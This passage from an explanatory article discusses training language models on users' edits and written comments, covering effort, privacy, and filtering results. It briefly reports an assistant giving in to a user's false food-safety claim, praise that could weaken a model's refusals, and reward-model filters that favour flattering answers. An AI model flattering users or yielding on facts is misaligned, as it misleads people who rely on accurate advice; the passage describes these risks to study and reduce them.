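Unlike a comment, an edit doesn't give a reason. A person who replaces parmesan with nutritional yeast might be vegan, be allergic to milk, or have run out of parmesan. If the system guesses "vegan", it will also remove eggs and honey. Gao and colleagues' method lets users read and correct the system's description of their preferences. It also leaves the shared model unchanged, which costs less than training a version for each user and doesn't risk invalidating the safety testing that the model passed before release.

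A company that wants to train on edits can combine the three signals that Misra and colleagues describe. They trained separate models on different signals, then chose a model for each new request according to how much users had edited each model's answers so far, while occasionally trying the others. In simulated writing tasks, this worked better than relying on one signal.

### What comments cost

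Writing a comment takes more effort than tapping a button. The follow-up messages with feedback in WildChat averaged 272 characters, and the people who write them may be no more typical of users than the people who press buttons. Finding the feedback within conversations also takes work. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini search whole conversations, it found only 36 per cent of the messages that people had marked as feedback, and 39 per cent of the messages it picked out were not feedback.

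Comments also reveal more about users than clicks do. For example, a user who writes "make it vegan, my doctor says my cholesterol is too high" discloses medical information. Liu and colleagues warn that training on conversations could leak private details. A company can reduce this risk by asking for consent, removing anything that identifies the user, and storing only the part of the comment it needs.

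Some comments encourage a model to behave harmfully. Liu and colleagues found that users sometimes praised a model for answering requests it should have refused, so training on praise could weaken its safeguards. Self-distillation alone can't distinguish hostile comments from helpful ones. Jin and colleagues instructed their model to follow safety guidelines when revising an answer, even if the user suggested otherwise.

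Honest mistakes may be harder to catch. If a user wrongly insists that cooked rice is safe to leave on the counter overnight and the assistant gives in, training on the revised answer may lead the model to give the same bad advice to people who never argued with it. Polite thanks for failed work can also mislead training. Before training on an answer revised to fit a user's factual correction, a team needs to check the correction against another source.

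Filtering removes many bad comments, but it can bring back the good-or-bad judgment that written feedback seemed to avoid. Jin and colleagues used comments to revise answers, then used a reward model's scalar scores to decide which revisions to train on. They discarded any revision that scored below the original, along with other pairs that looked unreliable. With this filtering, training on revised answers improved the user-based results by 23.4 points and the standard ones by 17.7. Without it, the gains were only 2.5 and 3.3 points.

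If that reward model learned from people's likes, the filter can favour flattering answers and reject an unwelcome correction. Self-distillation seems to depend less on selection. Qwen3-8B gained 1.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 after training on 14,000 randomly chosen conversations, though it lost 0.6 points on difficult mathematics and programming. With selected conversations, it gained 2.6 points on AlpacaEval 2. A team that filters can ask narrower questions than "is this better?", such as whether the revision is factually correct, whether it is safe, and whether the comment applies to other users. It should also read a sample of what each filter discards, since a filter that removes most complaints about errors would defeat the purpose of collecting them.
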